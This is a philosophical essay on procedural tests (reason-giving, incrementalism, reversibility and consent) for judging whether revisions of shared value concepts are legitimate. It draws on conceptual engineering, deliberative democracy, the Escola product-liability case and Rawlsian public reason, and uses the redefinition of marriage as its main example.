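# Procedural tests for legitimately revising moral and social concepts: reason-giving, incrementalism, reversibility and consent

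## Revising a shared concept, and why procedure is asked to justify it

Societies sometimes change what a shared concept covers. In 2015 the United States Supreme Court held that every state must let same-sex couples marry. Legal marriage, which for most of the country's history had covered only unions of a man and a woman, now also covered unions of two men or two women. Many people regard this as the correction of an old injustice. Others regard it as a mistake, and some of them also object that five judges had no right to redefine a word that belongs to everybody. That objection concerns procedure, so even someone who welcomes the result can take it seriously. What would make such a change legitimate, rather than an arbitrary act by whoever controlled the definition at the time?

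A concept revision is a change in what a shared concept covers or in what follows from applying it, whether or not the word stays the same. One reform can make both kinds of change. When legislatures abolished the rule that a husband could not legally rape his wife, "rape" came to cover more acts, while "marriage" covered the same couples with different rights attached. Rape and marriage are both value concepts, which people use to evaluate or to assign rights and duties. Harm, consent, family and person are others. Revising a value concept can affect people more directly than revising a scientific concept such as "planet", whose narrower 2006 definition changed some textbooks. A legislature that redefines "marriage", for example, changes who inherits and who may speak for a patient in hospital.

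### Did the concept change at all?

People who argue over a revision often disagree about whether one has taken place. *How Not to Change the Subject* (Haslanger, 2020) describes a visitor to the United States who loves the redbuds in Massachusetts and the trees she knows as spicewoods in Kentucky, then learns that they are the same species. Her beliefs about the trees improve, but "redbud" covers the same trees as before. Haslanger calls this epistemic amelioration, a better grasp of an unchanged content. Semantic amelioration changes the content. Her example is the metre, which official bodies have redefined at least six times since 1798, in some cases altering its length slightly. She also counts the reform of legal marriage as semantic amelioration, because it made possible a kind of legal marriage that had not been possible before.

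Correcting a misapplication of an existing concept does not revise it. For example, a registrar who turns away an eligible couple because she has misread the statute, and then corrects herself, is still using the same concept.

The choice among these descriptions matters in practice because applying an existing concept correctly is part of a judge's ordinary job, whereas changing the concept requires the standing to do so. Supporters of the wider definition therefore have a motive to say that marriage was always a committed union of two people and that the law had been misapplying the concept, and opponents have a motive to call the change a "redefinition".

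Philosophical theory has not settled whether admitting same-sex couples revised the concept of marriage or replaced it. Haslanger holds that a concept can survive a change of content if it keeps its function, which for marriage includes managing intimacy and the raising of children. On her simplified history, social, legal and religious marriage once more or less coincided in the United States; then people increasingly recognised same-sex couples as socially married, and pressure grew to bring law and religion into line. *How Not to Not Change the Subject*, a reply to Haslanger, objects that if the function had always been to pick out a certain intimate relationship between two people, same-sex couples already fulfilled it, and the old exclusion is hard to explain. If the exclusion came from the function, then the reform altered the function and, by Haslanger's own criterion, replaced the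 concept. The reply repairs the theory by separating a concept's proper function (capturing that relationship) from an accidental one (keeping same-sex couples out), so that marriage could lose the second and remain marriage. But this only helps someone who already thinks the exclusion was accidental. An opponent who believes that marriage exists to bind mothers and fathers to their children will include the man and the woman in the proper function, and the two sides will then disagree about what that function is.

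One popular answer is to distinguish a concept from its conceptions, as the political philosopher John Rawls did for justice. For Rawls, people share the concept of justice if they agree that just institutions make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, but their conceptions differ if they disagree about which distinctions are arbitrary and which balance is proper. On this model, the two sides in the marriage debate share a core and interpret it differently. Brun (2022), in *Re-engineering contested concepts*, grants that the model works for simple cases such as enfranchisement, where everyone agrees that the enfranchised are those with voting rights and argues only about who should have them, but he doubts that it applies much more widely. Anyone who proposes a common core must show that rivals accept it, and few do, because the proposed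 core usually reflects the proposer's own theory. Some of Rawls's critics rejected his core outright. "A union of two adults" and "a union of a man and a woman" would also be rejected as the core of marriage, since each decides the disputed case in advance.

On Brun's weaker alternative, two people avoid talking past each other if each can predict how the other will use the word in most simple, ordinary cases. They need to share some examples and platitudes, but not a definition. The parties to the marriage debate clearly meet this condition, since both say that the couple next door who wed forty years ago are married and that two business partners are not. Their disagreement is therefore real, and it is partly about how to use the word from now on. Brun points out that plain statements often work as proposals. For example, someone who says that North Korea is not a democracy, despite its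 official name, is urging others not to use "democracy" that way. "Marriage is between a man and a woman" and its denial can also work as proposals, and when they do, a dictionary cannot settle which one to adopt.

Brun treats any change in the rules for using a term as creating a different concept, and thinks it matters little whether we call this replacing or modifying the old one. That seems right for questions of legitimacy. When the definition of marriage changes, couples gain or lose the same rights under either description, and whoever made the change owes the same justification.

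### Conceptual engineering and its target

Philosophers call the deliberate revision of concepts conceptual engineering. Van de Poel's *The distinction between generic and specific concepts* (2025) describes it as a method for assessing, improving, adapting and disposing of concepts. Amelioration is the improving part. Thomasson's *Conceptual engineering* (2021) lists the occasions for such work, each with its own standard of success. A concept may generate paradoxes, and then success means dissolving them. It may no longer serve its purpose, as happened with "death" once ventilators and organ transplants made a more precise line necessary. It may serve a purpose that people reject on reflection, as pejoratives do. Or people may need a concept for a new purpose, as they did when they coined "human rights". Reformers mostly placed "marriage" among the concepts that serve an objectionable purpose.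 Pollock's *Conceptual Engineering and Semantic Deference* (2019) cites the argument that denying marriage to lesbians and gay men helped sustain a picture of them as defective citizens. It also separates the conceptual project from the legal one, since a person could want the concept broadened and still want the state to abolish marriage as a legal institution.

Haslanger's earlier work supplies three terms for describing the start and the goal of an ameliorative project. As *Amelioration vs Perversion* (Marques 2020) summarizes them, the manifest concept is the one people think guides how they sort cases, the operative concept is the one that matches how they actually sort them, and the target concept is the one they should use, all things considered. In the marriage dispute, someone who thinks the manifest concept was "two people committed to a shared life" will see an operative concept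 that fell short of it, and will describe the reform as bringing practice into line with what people already professed. Someone who thinks the manifest and operative concepts both required a man and a woman will see the reform as a move to a new target. Choosing a target also raises the hard question of who gets to decide which concept people should use, all things considered.

That question is more pressing for some concepts than for others. Van de Poel contrasts specific concepts, which experts design for a defined task ("meaningful human control" over a self-driving car), with generic ones such as freedom or responsibility, which many practices use for many purposes. He argues that designing a generic concept is usually infeasible, normatively questionable or both, and that such concepts change only through interventions that are ultimately social and political. Marriage looks generic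 by this standard, because law, religion and families each use the concept in their own way. A legislature can stipulate what "marriage" means in its statutes from a given date, but not what congregations or families mean by it.

### Good intentions, and authority over other people's concepts

Most people who try to revise a moral concept believe they are improving it. Since their sincerity settles so little, Marques asks how anyone can assess whether such projects are morally and politically legitimate. She cites Victor Klemperer, a scholar who lived through Nazi rule and kept a diary of its language, who recorded how "fanatical" became a term of praise and fused with "heroic". She also cites a Soviet citizen who had doubts about the Five Year Plan but justified it to himself by the conviction that he was helping to build a new society. Another philosopher had proposed a feasibility test,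 under which a concept should be engineered only if it could come to represent social reality accurately. Marques replies that a project could pass that test and still be illegitimate. Weighing consequences is no more reliable, since nobody knows all of them in advance. Marques would instead rule out "meaning perversions", revisions that do harm or that attach a word's favorable associations to something unfit for them. This test judges the content of a revision, so two people who disagree about whether same-sex unions are fit to be called marriage will reach opposite results when they apply it.

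Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, describes the authority problem as that of explaining to people whom reformers urge to adopt a concept why they have reason to adopt it and arrange their affairs in its terms. He separates two easily confused kinds of authority. Authority in use is the hold a concept has on someone who already uses it. For example, a county clerk who works with the statutory concept of marriage can get a case right or wrong, and others may correct her. Authority of use concerns whether she, or anyone, has reason to accept that hold in the first place. An ethnographer can understand what the Sabbath is and what it forbids without observing it. Similarly, an opponent of the 2015 decision can apply the new legal definition correctly and still ask why he should live by it.

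Queloz argues that precision and consistency seldom give people enough reason to adopt a revised concept. His example is "person", a vague concept that some philosophers have tried to sharpen for debates about abortion. If the sharpened concept permits infanticide in cases where the old one made it abhorrent, its precision gives people little reason to act on it. On his account, a concept has authority to the extent that it serves concerns its users now have and would endorse on reflection. He also thinks philosophers' long-standing worry about "changing the subject" is at bottom about authority, because people want continuity so that the new concept still serves the concerns that made them need the old one.

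This is a good answer for one person or for a group whose concerns agree, but it is less helpful when concerns conflict. A same-sex couple wants equal standing and a secure claim on each other's pensions, while a religious traditionalist wants public law to keep honouring the way of life to which he has committed himself. Both concerns might well survive reflection, but the law will apply one definition of marriage to all of them.

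### Correctness, legitimacy and acceptance

People conflate three properties of a revision: correctness, legitimacy and acceptance. A revision is correct if the new concept is better than the old one, morally or otherwise. It is legitimate if those bound by it have reason to accept it as binding, even if they think it wrong. It is accepted if the public goes along with it, which is a matter for surveys rather than argument.

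Any of these can occur without the others. A dictator might widen the definition of marriage by decree, and the new definition might be correct. A fair vote might reach the wrong result. After the war, Klemperer met young Germans who sincerely wanted to unlearn what the Nazi regime had taught them but still used "heroism" in the Nazi sense. That revision was neither correct nor legitimate, yet it outlived the regime that imposed it.

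Acceptance also comes in degrees. Pollock notes that a person can master a new concept purely to obstruct it more effectively, so for a reform to succeed, people must endorse the concept as well as understand it. For projects aimed at equality, she argues that they must endorse it for the right moral reasons and not because everyone else has. Legitimacy requires something different and in one respect much less, since people don't have to endorse the decision. A clerk can think the Supreme Court got marriage wrong and still issue the licence because she regards the decision as binding.

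Correctness and legitimacy can differ, which is why the losing side, and often the winning side too, turns to procedure. If reformers defend the new definition by saying it is right, their opponents will deny that and can say the same of the old one just as sincerely. Each side can sometimes keep its own definition, as churches do, but a pension fund needs a single definition of "widow" to know whom to pay. The two sides may still be able to agree on how to decide, since a person can judge a method fair without knowing or liking its result. People who lose by a method they think fair have a reason to comply that the winners' confidence would not give them.

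Relying on procedure has its own weaknesses. People can often guess which result a court or a referendum will produce, so they favour the method likely to give the result they want. A procedure also requires a decision about who takes part, and when the concept under revision is "person" or "citizen", that decision is part of the dispute. Agreement on method is therefore easier to reach than agreement on substance in many cases, though by no means all.

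### The four tests

Three traditions of legal and political thought offer criteria for judging how people make a binding change, whatever its content. Applied to concept revision, these criteria yield four tests.

Reason-giving requires those who revise a concept to explain why, publicly, to the people it will bind. The test comes mainly from deliberative democratic theory, which ties a decision's legitimacy to a public exchange of reasons. Common-law judges follow a version of it when they publish their opinions. Public-reason liberalism adds that rules binding everyone need reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

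Incrementalism requires a concept to change in small steps, each justified in light of what came before. The idea comes from the common law of precedent, under which a court must either follow an earlier decision or distinguish it by showing that the new case differs in a relevant way.

Reversibility requires that people can undo the change later. Common-law courts can overrule their own past decisions as wrongly decided. Deliberative theorists defend a principle of provisionality, under which a decision binds for now but stays open to challenge.

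The consent test requires that the people whom the revised concept will bind agree to it, directly or through representatives, or at least that they would have reason to agree. The test comes from public-reason liberalism, which took it from the older idea of a social contract. It is especially difficult to apply to conceptual revision, because a revision can change the concepts people use to judge whether to agree.

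A revision can pass one of these tests and fail another. A court that widens marriage explains its reasons at length without asking for anyone's consent, while voters in a referendum can consent or refuse without giving reasons. Could anyone also hold developers, or an AI system itself, to the same four tests when they revise the value concepts in that system's goals?

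## Giving reasons in public: deliberation and judicial opinions

If a county clerk has to apply a new definition of marriage, the reason-giving test requires someone to explain to her why it changed. Deliberative democrats have said the most about who must give that explanation and what would count as one.

### What deliberative democrats require

In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson give a standard account of deliberative democracy. They argue that people who govern themselves as equals must justify their decisions to one another with reasons the others can accept and understand. Leaders must give reasons and respond to the reasons citizens give in return. Citizens also owe one another reasons, since they impose laws on one another. Not everything requires deliberation. Interest groups may bargain, for example, and executives may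 order secret operations, as long as someone justifies such methods at some point in a deliberative process.

Gutmann and Thompson require reasons that people seeking fair terms of cooperation could not reasonably reject, a standard that belongs to the public-reason test. Neither "because the majority wants it" nor a bare claim that a policy serves the national interest meets this requirement.

They also require reasons to be accessible. People must exchange them in the open, and listeners must be able to understand their essential content. A legislator who defended a definition of marriage solely by citing a revelation would fail the second requirement, even if she did so in public. Technical evidence is acceptable if the experts explain the basis of their conclusions in ways citizens can follow, and if citizens have some independent ground for trusting them, such as a good record or rival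 experts who check their work. A legislature could rely on studies of child-rearing that met these conditions.

In The Hedgehog Review's *An Interview with Amy Gutmann* (2001), Gutmann lists publicity and accountability among the principles of deliberative democracy, and adds that their interpretation is itself open to deliberation. Publicity, the demand for openness just described, need not cover every conversation, since judges confer in private and then publish their opinions. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno 2017) argues more generally that secrecy and transparency complement each other. Accountability determines who can demand reasons. If lawmakers owe reasons to everyone their laws bind, a state legislator must explain her vote on a marriage bill to couples outside her district as well as to her own voters.

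Elections are a poor way to make officials explain their decisions. A voter who dislikes a legislator's marriage bill but likes the same legislator's tax policy has one vote to cover both. In *Reason-Giving and Accountability*, Staszewski (2012) doubts that elections make officials accountable for specific policy choices, and contrasts electoral accountability with a deliberative kind based on giving reasons.

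### Habermas's discourse principle

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas states the underlying idea as a principle he calls (D). In Habermas (1998), a norm can claim validity only if everyone concerned could agree to it as a participant in a practical discourse, meaning an argument governed by rules and aimed at agreement. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out the rules. Anyone able to speak and act may take part, question or introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may use coercion to stop them. Speakers must also mean what they say and, if asked, justify an assertion or explain why they will not. In 1992 Habermas widened (D) to cover all norms of action, including legal ones, so it applies to a statutory definition of marriage.

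Taken literally, (D) is too demanding to serve as a test, because nobody can hold a discussion with everyone affected by a marriage law, some of whom are not yet born. Habermas therefore lets participants speak for absent people by imagining their point of view. Critics reply that his theory then loses most of what was meant to distinguish it from theories in which a single thinker imagines what everyone would accept. A reformer and a traditionalist can each imagine a discussion that ends in their favour. The rules of discourse are easier to use, because an observer can check whether people had a chance to question a proposal and whether anyone answered them.

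Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, turns the same thought into a condition of mutual justifiability. The people who have to comply with a decision must be able to see that it is correct, and any agreement on it must rest on reasons they can also see. A government that reached the right definition of marriage but refused to explain it would fail this condition. On her view, a fair process gives everyone an equal opportunity to help shape the public justification or contest it, but not equal influence over the outcome, since better reasons should have more influence.

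### A judgment as a set of reasons

Common-law judges have explained their decisions in public for centuries. A typical judgment sets out the facts, the issue the court must decide, the court's reasoning, its ruling on the law for similar cases, and which party wins. The California Supreme Court's judgment in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944) includes all five.

Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles of Coca-Cola from a case to a refrigerator when the fourth one exploded and cut her hand badly. Someone at the restaurant threw away the pieces, and she could not identify a specific careless act by the bottling company. The issue was whether she could rely on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the accident alone. It applies only if the defendant had exclusive control of the thing that caused the injury and such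 accidents do not ordinarily happen without negligence.

Chief Justice Gibson, writing for the majority, reasoned that overfilling would normally mean carelessness and that a proper inspection would catch a visible flaw. Hidden flaws were a harder question, because a year earlier the same court had overturned an injured plaintiff's award against a dairy for lack of evidence that a reasonable inspection would have found the defect. This time, an engineer from the glassmaker had testified that the company tested about one bottle in 600 at 450 pounds per square inch, when normal pressure was below 50, and that its tests were "pretty near" infallible. The court concluded that new bottles were unlikely to have hidden flaws and inferred that such flaws did not develop later. It ruled that the doctrine can apply even after the bottler has handed over the bottle, provided the plaintiff shows that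 nothing altered it afterwards. Escola, who had received $42.60 in workers' compensation, therefore kept the jury's award, which *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.: Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case, puts at $2,900.

Setting a decision out like this lets the loser challenge it in several ways. The bottler could dispute the facts, deny that the inference followed, or accept both and argue that the ruling did not cover its case. Outsiders can do the same long afterwards. In *The Democratic Common Law*, published 67 years after the opinion, Steilen (2011) argued that its central inference fails because the engineer's evidence did not show that the bottler was at fault for a hidden flaw in the bottle that reached Escola.

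### Traynor's concurrence

Justice Roger Traynor agreed that Escola should win, but for different reasons, which he gave in a separate opinion called a concurrence. He wanted manufacturers to be liable for injuries from defective products even when they had taken all reasonable care. Responsibility for an injury is a value concept, and Traynor proposed to revise it openly.

His opinion begins with policy. Manufacturers can anticipate hazards that the public cannot, and can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers. To critics of judge-made law, this looks like a judge enacting his own preferences, or "playing king", in Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia's phrase. But Steilen argues that Traynor relies mainly on the survey of existing California law that follows. Juries could already find for the plaintiff under *res ipsa* however careful the manufacturer had been.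 A criminal statute punished makers of adulterated food without proof of fault. Retailers impliedly guaranteed that their goods were safe, and courts had extended a similar guarantee from food manufacturers to consumers who had no contract with them. Traynor concluded that California already imposed strict liability in some cases, so there was "no reason not to fix that responsibility openly".

A manufacturer who rejected Traynor's economics would still have to explain why exploding bottles should be treated differently from spoiled food. The concurrence was not binding, so lawyers and scholars could argue about it before it became law. The California Supreme Court still applied the majority's test in a later case about a beer bottle, before adopting strict liability in 1963.

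### Do judges answer to the public?

Steilen uses the case to argue that judge-made law should share the legitimacy of deliberated legislation, if deliberative democrats are right about where that legitimacy comes from. They hold that enacted law is legitimate because it emerges from an exchange of reasons directed at the people it binds. Common-law adjudication has the same structure. Each side argues, and the court must justify its decision to the loser and to others it affects. Because these people start from different views, the court needs reasons with broad appeal. A disappointed party can ask for reconsideration or appeal. Steilen thinks adjudication does better than legislation in one respect, because litigants argue directly before the body that decides, which few citizens do in a legislature. He quotes the legal scholar Edward Levi, who wrote that litigants "are bound by something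 they helped to make".

An obvious objection is that litigants are not the public. A waitress and a bottling company argued *Escola*, but strict liability would bind every manufacturer in California and affect the price of everything they sold. Steilen answers that the court addresses its reasons to everyone the ruling affects, and that anyone it later binds can argue in court that the rule should not apply to them. This works fairly well for manufacturers, who will have plenty of lawsuits in which to object, but less well for someone who thinks a court has redefined marriage wrongly and whose own legal rights are unchanged, since he will usually have no case to bring. Steilen also says that anyone can use a court to their advantage because appearing there consists merely in offering reasons, although in practice litigants usually also have to pay a lawyer.

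Critics also object that many judges are unelected. Steilen points out that most American state judges face voters. By the figures he cites, supreme court justices stood for election in 21 states and faced election after appointment in 17 more. This doesn't answer the objection for the federal Supreme Court, whose justices never face voters. His better argument is that a legislator can win re-election without justifying herself to people outside her district or to minorities with few votes, whereas a judge has to give the losing side reasons. He concedes that a body made up wholly of unelected officers is not democratic and that judicial independence matters to the comparison, but he thinks this affects how much legitimacy its decisions have, not whether they have any. That seems right for private law such as product liability, which he set out to defend and which a legislature can change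 by ordinary statute. A constitutional ruling on marriage leaves legislators much less room to respond, so its legitimacy depends more on the court's reasons.

### Where the test breaks down

Stated reasons can be rationalisations. Jeremy Bentham, the English legal reformer, complained that judges decided on private grounds and hid them behind legal reasoning that only lawyers could follow. Scalia thought judges could adjust what an earlier case stood for to suit the occasion. Gutmann and Thompson discuss the same problem in the debate over the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where each side suspected that the other's reasons were cover for partisan politics. They reply that stated reasons have consequences whatever the motive. Because the Bush administration had cited weapons of mass destruction, critics could later show that the claim was false and hold the government to account for it. Steilen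 adds that although an argument is easy to invent, it is hard to get past an opponent who wants to expose it.

These replies are convincing for factual claims, such as claims about weapons that inspectors can look for. Nobody can inspect the claim that marriage is essentially about commitment, but a court that gives this as its reason can expect someone to ask why three committed adults may not marry, and its answer must fit what it said before. Sincerity, which Habermas includes in his rules, is therefore not a useful part of the test. Observers can rarely establish what a judge or minister really thought, but they can check whether the stated reason holds up.

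Majorities often decide without giving reasons, as when voters in a referendum mark a secret ballot. *What Will You Tell Them When They Ask You?* (2026) describes ordinary citizens' formal unaccountability as part of what makes rule democratic, and traces it back to classical Athens. Gutmann and Thompson accept that deliberation usually has to end in a vote, and ask only that people justify the use of voting. Other theorists look for deliberation across the whole political system. *Deliberative Systems* (2012) proposes a division of labour among the system's parts, and Habermas expects informal public debate to feed into parliament. On this view, the people who draft and campaign for a referendum owe reasons, even though individual voters do not. Unlike a couple who lose in court and can read the court's reasons, a couple who lose a referendum cannot tell which of the campaign's arguments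 persuaded voters, or whether any did.

Compromise wording causes a different problem. Gutmann and Thompson recommend an "economy of moral disagreement", which means choosing justifications that minimise one's differences with opponents. In their example, the state gives same-sex and opposite-sex unions the same legal rights while leaving religious bodies free to recognise either or neither. "Union" may be attractive because each side can read its own view into it, so nobody has to explain whether marriage has changed. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge that some people would still demand the name "marriage", while others would want to force religious associations to comply. When a compromise states which questions it leaves unsettled, people can argue about them.

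Traynor complained that courts were in effect imposing liability without negligence while still calling it negligence. He also listed several legal fictions they had used to extend food manufacturers' guarantees to consumers. Keeping the word "negligence" made it harder for people to notice the change and object to it.

Finally, some speakers get a poor hearing because of how they argue. Gutmann and Thompson acknowledge the objection that informal norms of deliberation can exclude people even when no law does. Feminist critics of Habermas, notably Seyla Benhabib, argued that his abstract moral standpoint leaves too little room for care and responsibility towards particular people. His defenders can reply that the rules of discourse let people express needs and desires, and that he asks participants to take up one another's perspectives. In their short essay *The purpose of deliberative democracy,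 part 2*, Gutmann and Thompson want forums to include as many excluded voices as possible, even at the risk of sharper conflict.

Being allowed to speak does not guarantee an answer, though. Suppose a woman tells a legislative committee that a hospital kept her from her dying partner. She has given a reason for changing the law even if she says nothing about equality or the function of marriage, and a committee that only thanks her has not dealt with that reason. Those making the decision should therefore have a duty to work out what she is objecting to and respond to it.

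### The test in usable form

Anyone who makes or proposes a revision must explain publicly what is changing and why, in terms that the people it will bind can follow and dispute. They must respond to the main objections of those who stand to lose, however those objections were expressed, and the losers must have a forum to contest the response. Whoever gives the reasons does not have to prove their own sincerity or persuade the losers.

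A revision fails if its makers give no reasons, or if their only reason is that they had the votes or the authority. It also fails if they decide on a ground the losing side had no chance to contest, which Steilen considers the greatest threat to the legitimacy of judicial decisions. And it fails if they keep the old word, apply it differently and deny that anything has changed. Traynor's concurrence easily passes the test. The *Escola* majority is harder to judge, because it published its reasoning and answered the bottler, but in Traynor's view it stretched "negligence" without admitting it. A referendum on marriage can pass the test even if the voters give no reasons, as long as those who drafted the question and campaigned for the change answered the people who would lose by it.

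## Which reasons count: the public-reason test

A campaign to redefine marriage could publish its reasons and answer every objection, yet still rely on premises that only its supporters accept. Suppose it defended the change entirely from the teaching of one church and explained that teaching to everyone. Its opponents would understand the argument, but public-reason liberals say it would give them no reason to treat the result as binding. These liberals have tried to work out which reasons would do better.

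### Rawls on legitimacy

Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, starts from the fact that free people go on disagreeing about religion, morality and the good life even when they reason well. He calls their general outlooks, secular as well as religious, comprehensive doctrines. Since no doctrine will persuade everyone, citizens need other reasons to offer one another when they use state power. Under his principle of legitimacy, people who exercise political power must sincerely believe that their reasons are sufficient, and must also reasonably think that other citizens might reasonably accept those reasons as free and equal persons. This requires more than giving reasons that others can understand. Michael Servetus could understand why the Protestant reformer John Calvin wanted to burn him for heresy, but nobody could expect him to accept Calvin's reasons.

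Reasonable citizens, in this sense, offer others fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do, even when doing so is somewhat to their disadvantage. They also accept what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, the ordinary causes of disagreement among competent people, such as conflicting evidence, different life experiences and vague concepts. A clever, kind person would still be unreasonable if they would use the state to enforce the whole truth as they see it.

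The definition is open to an objection from the philosopher Joseph Raz, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* presents as a dilemma. If almost anyone counts as reasonable, a racist can veto a law against discrimination. If the standard is high, the law is justified only to imaginary people who already share its values. Rawls sets a fairly high standard. The philosopher Gerald Gaus sets a lower one, based on what people would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from where they actually start. Many opponents of same-sex marriage would clearly count as reasonable under Gaus's standard, but under Rawls's, that depends on whether they would accept limits on using the law to enforce their doctrine.

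Rawls holds that a majority's decision binds even those who think it mistaken, if officials and citizens vote in line with public reason. Catholics who lose a vote on abortion, for example, may go on arguing and need not have abortions themselves, but they may not resist the law by force. He applies the demands of public reason only to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and mainly to judges, officials and candidates for office, while exempting sermons and newspapers. These demands plausibly cover marriage law, because he counts the family as part of the basic structure of society.

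### The proviso on religious argument

Under what Rawls calls the proviso, anyone may bring a comprehensive doctrine, including a religious one, into political debate at any time, provided that proper political reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion are given in due course. He thinks the abolitionists and the civil rights movement met this condition, however religious their language, because their doctrines supported basic constitutional values. A legislator may cite the Good Samaritan in support of a welfare bill if she then defends the bill in political terms.

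Rawls doesn't specify how long "in due course" lasts or who must supply the missing political reasons, saying that people must work this out in practice. This vagueness matters in a referendum on marriage, because a political reason given a year after polling day cannot have helped anyone decide how to vote.

Secular doctrines, like religious ones, need support from public reasons. An argument that homosexual relationships are unworthy of human beings doesn't become public merely because it leaves out God. The same limit applies to supporters of reform. Rawls accepts political autonomy, meaning citizens' legal independence and equal share in power, as a public value, but he excludes the ideal of a self-examined, self-chosen life, which many religious citizens reject. A campaigner who praises wider marriage laws for promoting that ideal still needs to give her opponents a public reason.

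### Shared reasons, or a reason for each person

Public-reason liberals disagree about whether citizens must draw on a shared set of reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, their common principle is that a coercive law is justified to a public if and only if each member has sufficient reason to endorse it. The consensus view requires these to be reasons that everyone can recognise as valid, while the convergence view allows each person to have entirely different reasons, including religious ones. The entry compares convergence to trading apples for bananas, where both parties are better off and neither needs to care why the other wanted the fruit.

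Jonathan Quong, the leading defender of consensus, lets citizens endorse a law for different reasons. One may support it for equal opportunity and another for religious freedom, as long as both citizens accept both values as relevant and each value plausibly supports the law. Gaus, the leading defender of convergence, lets a person rely on reasons that others reject.

Suppose a society of three people is deciding whether same-sex couples may marry. Ana wants the law to treat couples equally. Ben wants the children whom same-sex couples already raise to have secure legal ties to both parents. Chloe believes that God made marriage for a man and a woman, and she thinks the new law would teach people a falsehood about something sacred. The change passes Quong's version of the test, because all three accept equality and children's welfare as valid considerations and Chloe's objection rests only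 on her religious doctrine. It fails Gaus's version if Chloe, after a respectable amount of reasoning by her own standards, still has more reason to reject the new law than to accept it.

The results can also be reversed. Suppose the three consider abolishing divorce instead. Chloe believes that God forbids divorce, Ben's different religion also forbids it, and Ana holds a philosophy on which an unbreakable vow is the highest use of freedom. Each has a sufficient reason, so the proposal passes Gaus's version, but it fails Quong's unless somebody finds a reason all three can share.

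Defenders of convergence argue that if the point is to justify a law to each person, it shouldn't matter that the justifications differ. Rawls replies that justifying a law to one group after another fails to give citizens a shared basis for it. Critics also worry about how anyone will interpret a law that rests on unrelated reasons, which seems especially serious for concepts. If a wife disappears and her husband asks to remarry, a judge has to decide whether the marriage still exists. The judge will want to know why divorce was abolished, and Ana, Ben and Chloe will each give a different reason.

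### What stands when a proposal fails

When Quong's version excludes a reason, the legislature can still decide using the remaining reasons. If those support both sides, citizens vote for whichever balance of political values they sincerely think most reasonable. In Gaus's version, an objection like Chloe's defeats the proposal, so he has to say what rule applies instead.

Gaus, like many liberals, presumes in favour of liberty, so whoever wants to interfere with others has to justify it, and the fallback is to have no rule on the matter, not automatically to keep the old one. According to a review of Gaus's *The Order of Public Reason* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, people may rank the acceptable rules differently, but all of them must prefer any acceptable rule to none. Gaus calls the rules that pass this test the eligible set. For marriage, "no rule" would mean that couples could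 hold weddings and sign contracts, but nobody would inherit or speak for a patient simply by being a spouse.

Suppose the three people rank the options like this:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | wider definition | no marriage law | old definition |
| Ben | wider definition | old definition | no marriage law |
| Chloe | old definition | no marriage law | wider definition |

Chloe's objection rules out the wider definition of marriage and Ana's rules out the old one, so the state has to stop marrying people altogether, which is the outcome Ben likes least. The old definition gets no priority for being older, because if existing law were the fallback, Chloe's objection alone would preserve it, while Ana's equally strong objection would have no effect.

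Critics think this version gives so many people a veto that few laws would survive. Gaus answers that people usually prefer an imperfect shared rule to none, because they lose so much without one. If Ana and Chloe both moved "no marriage law" to last place, both definitions would be eligible. To settle which eligible rule prevails, Gaus relies on social evolution, in which people gradually settle on one rule as more of them follow it. At that stage the old concept regains an advantage, since everyone already knows how to use it.

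Because the presumption is against coercion, it arguably does not require the state to justify refusing to recognise a marriage, since the refusal does not stop the couple living together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the legal recognition of marriage as a case that theories concerned only with coercion may wrongly leave out. Colin Bird would also require justification for non-coercive laws that affect citizens' status. His position seems better suited to value concepts, because revising them often changes people's standing before it changes what anyone forces them to do.

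### "Marriage is between a man and a woman"

Opponents of same-sex marriage often argue that marriage is by definition between a man and a woman, so a law can no more marry two women than it can make a square round. If this only describes how the word has been used, it is no reason to keep the definition, just as a dictionary that defined "voter" as a man would have been no reason to deny women the vote.

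Sherif Girgis, Robert George and Ryan Anderson offer a much stronger argument in *What Is Marriage?* (2010), an article they later expanded into a book. They claim to describe what marriage is, whatever people call it. On their account, marriage is a comprehensive union of two people, in body as well as mind, which having and raising children naturally fulfils. They argue that bodies truly unite only when they act together towards a single biological end, and that reproduction is the only such end that takes two people. Infertile couples can still marry because they perform the same kind of act, much as a baseball team that loses is still a team. Girgis, George and Anderson do not appeal to revelation. They also challenge their opponents to explain why, if marriage is mainly an intense emotional bond, it should be limited to two people, exclusive or lifelong, and why the state should register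 it but not friendships.

Under Rawls's criteria, the claim that bodies unite only in reproductive acts is a premise from a contested doctrine. He considers secular arguments of this kind, including one by the natural-law philosopher John Finnis, and treats them as he treats religious ones. The political scientist Stephen Macedo argues along similar lines in *Just Married* (2015), which defends both same-sex marriage and monogamy. A citizen can be well informed and fair-minded without believing the claim, and many married people do not think their marriages depend on it.

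A claim about children would be different. Rawls holds that government has a legitimate interest in the family because society has to raise and educate its next generation. Evidence that same-sex marriages were destructive to raising children would fall within that interest, but objections to such marriages as such would not. He does not decide the question, because his aim is to illustrate which considerations count. The claim that children do worse is therefore a public reason that does not depend on the definition of marriage, and research can show that it is false.

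Girgis, George and Anderson reply, with good reason, that the state cannot be neutral about what marriage is, because any law that recognises some relationships and not others relies on a view about which ones are marriages. Ralph Wedgwood's *The Fundamental Argument for Same-Sex Marriage* (1999) suggests how a liberal might answer without a rival theory of what marriage essentially is. Marriage has a social meaning, in that people generally expect spouses to share a sexual relationship, a household and a lasting commitment. Many couples want to make a commitment that others will understand in this way. If the law allows this for some couples and refuses it to others, it treats them unequally, and the refusal needs a justification that does not depend on a disputed view of the good life.

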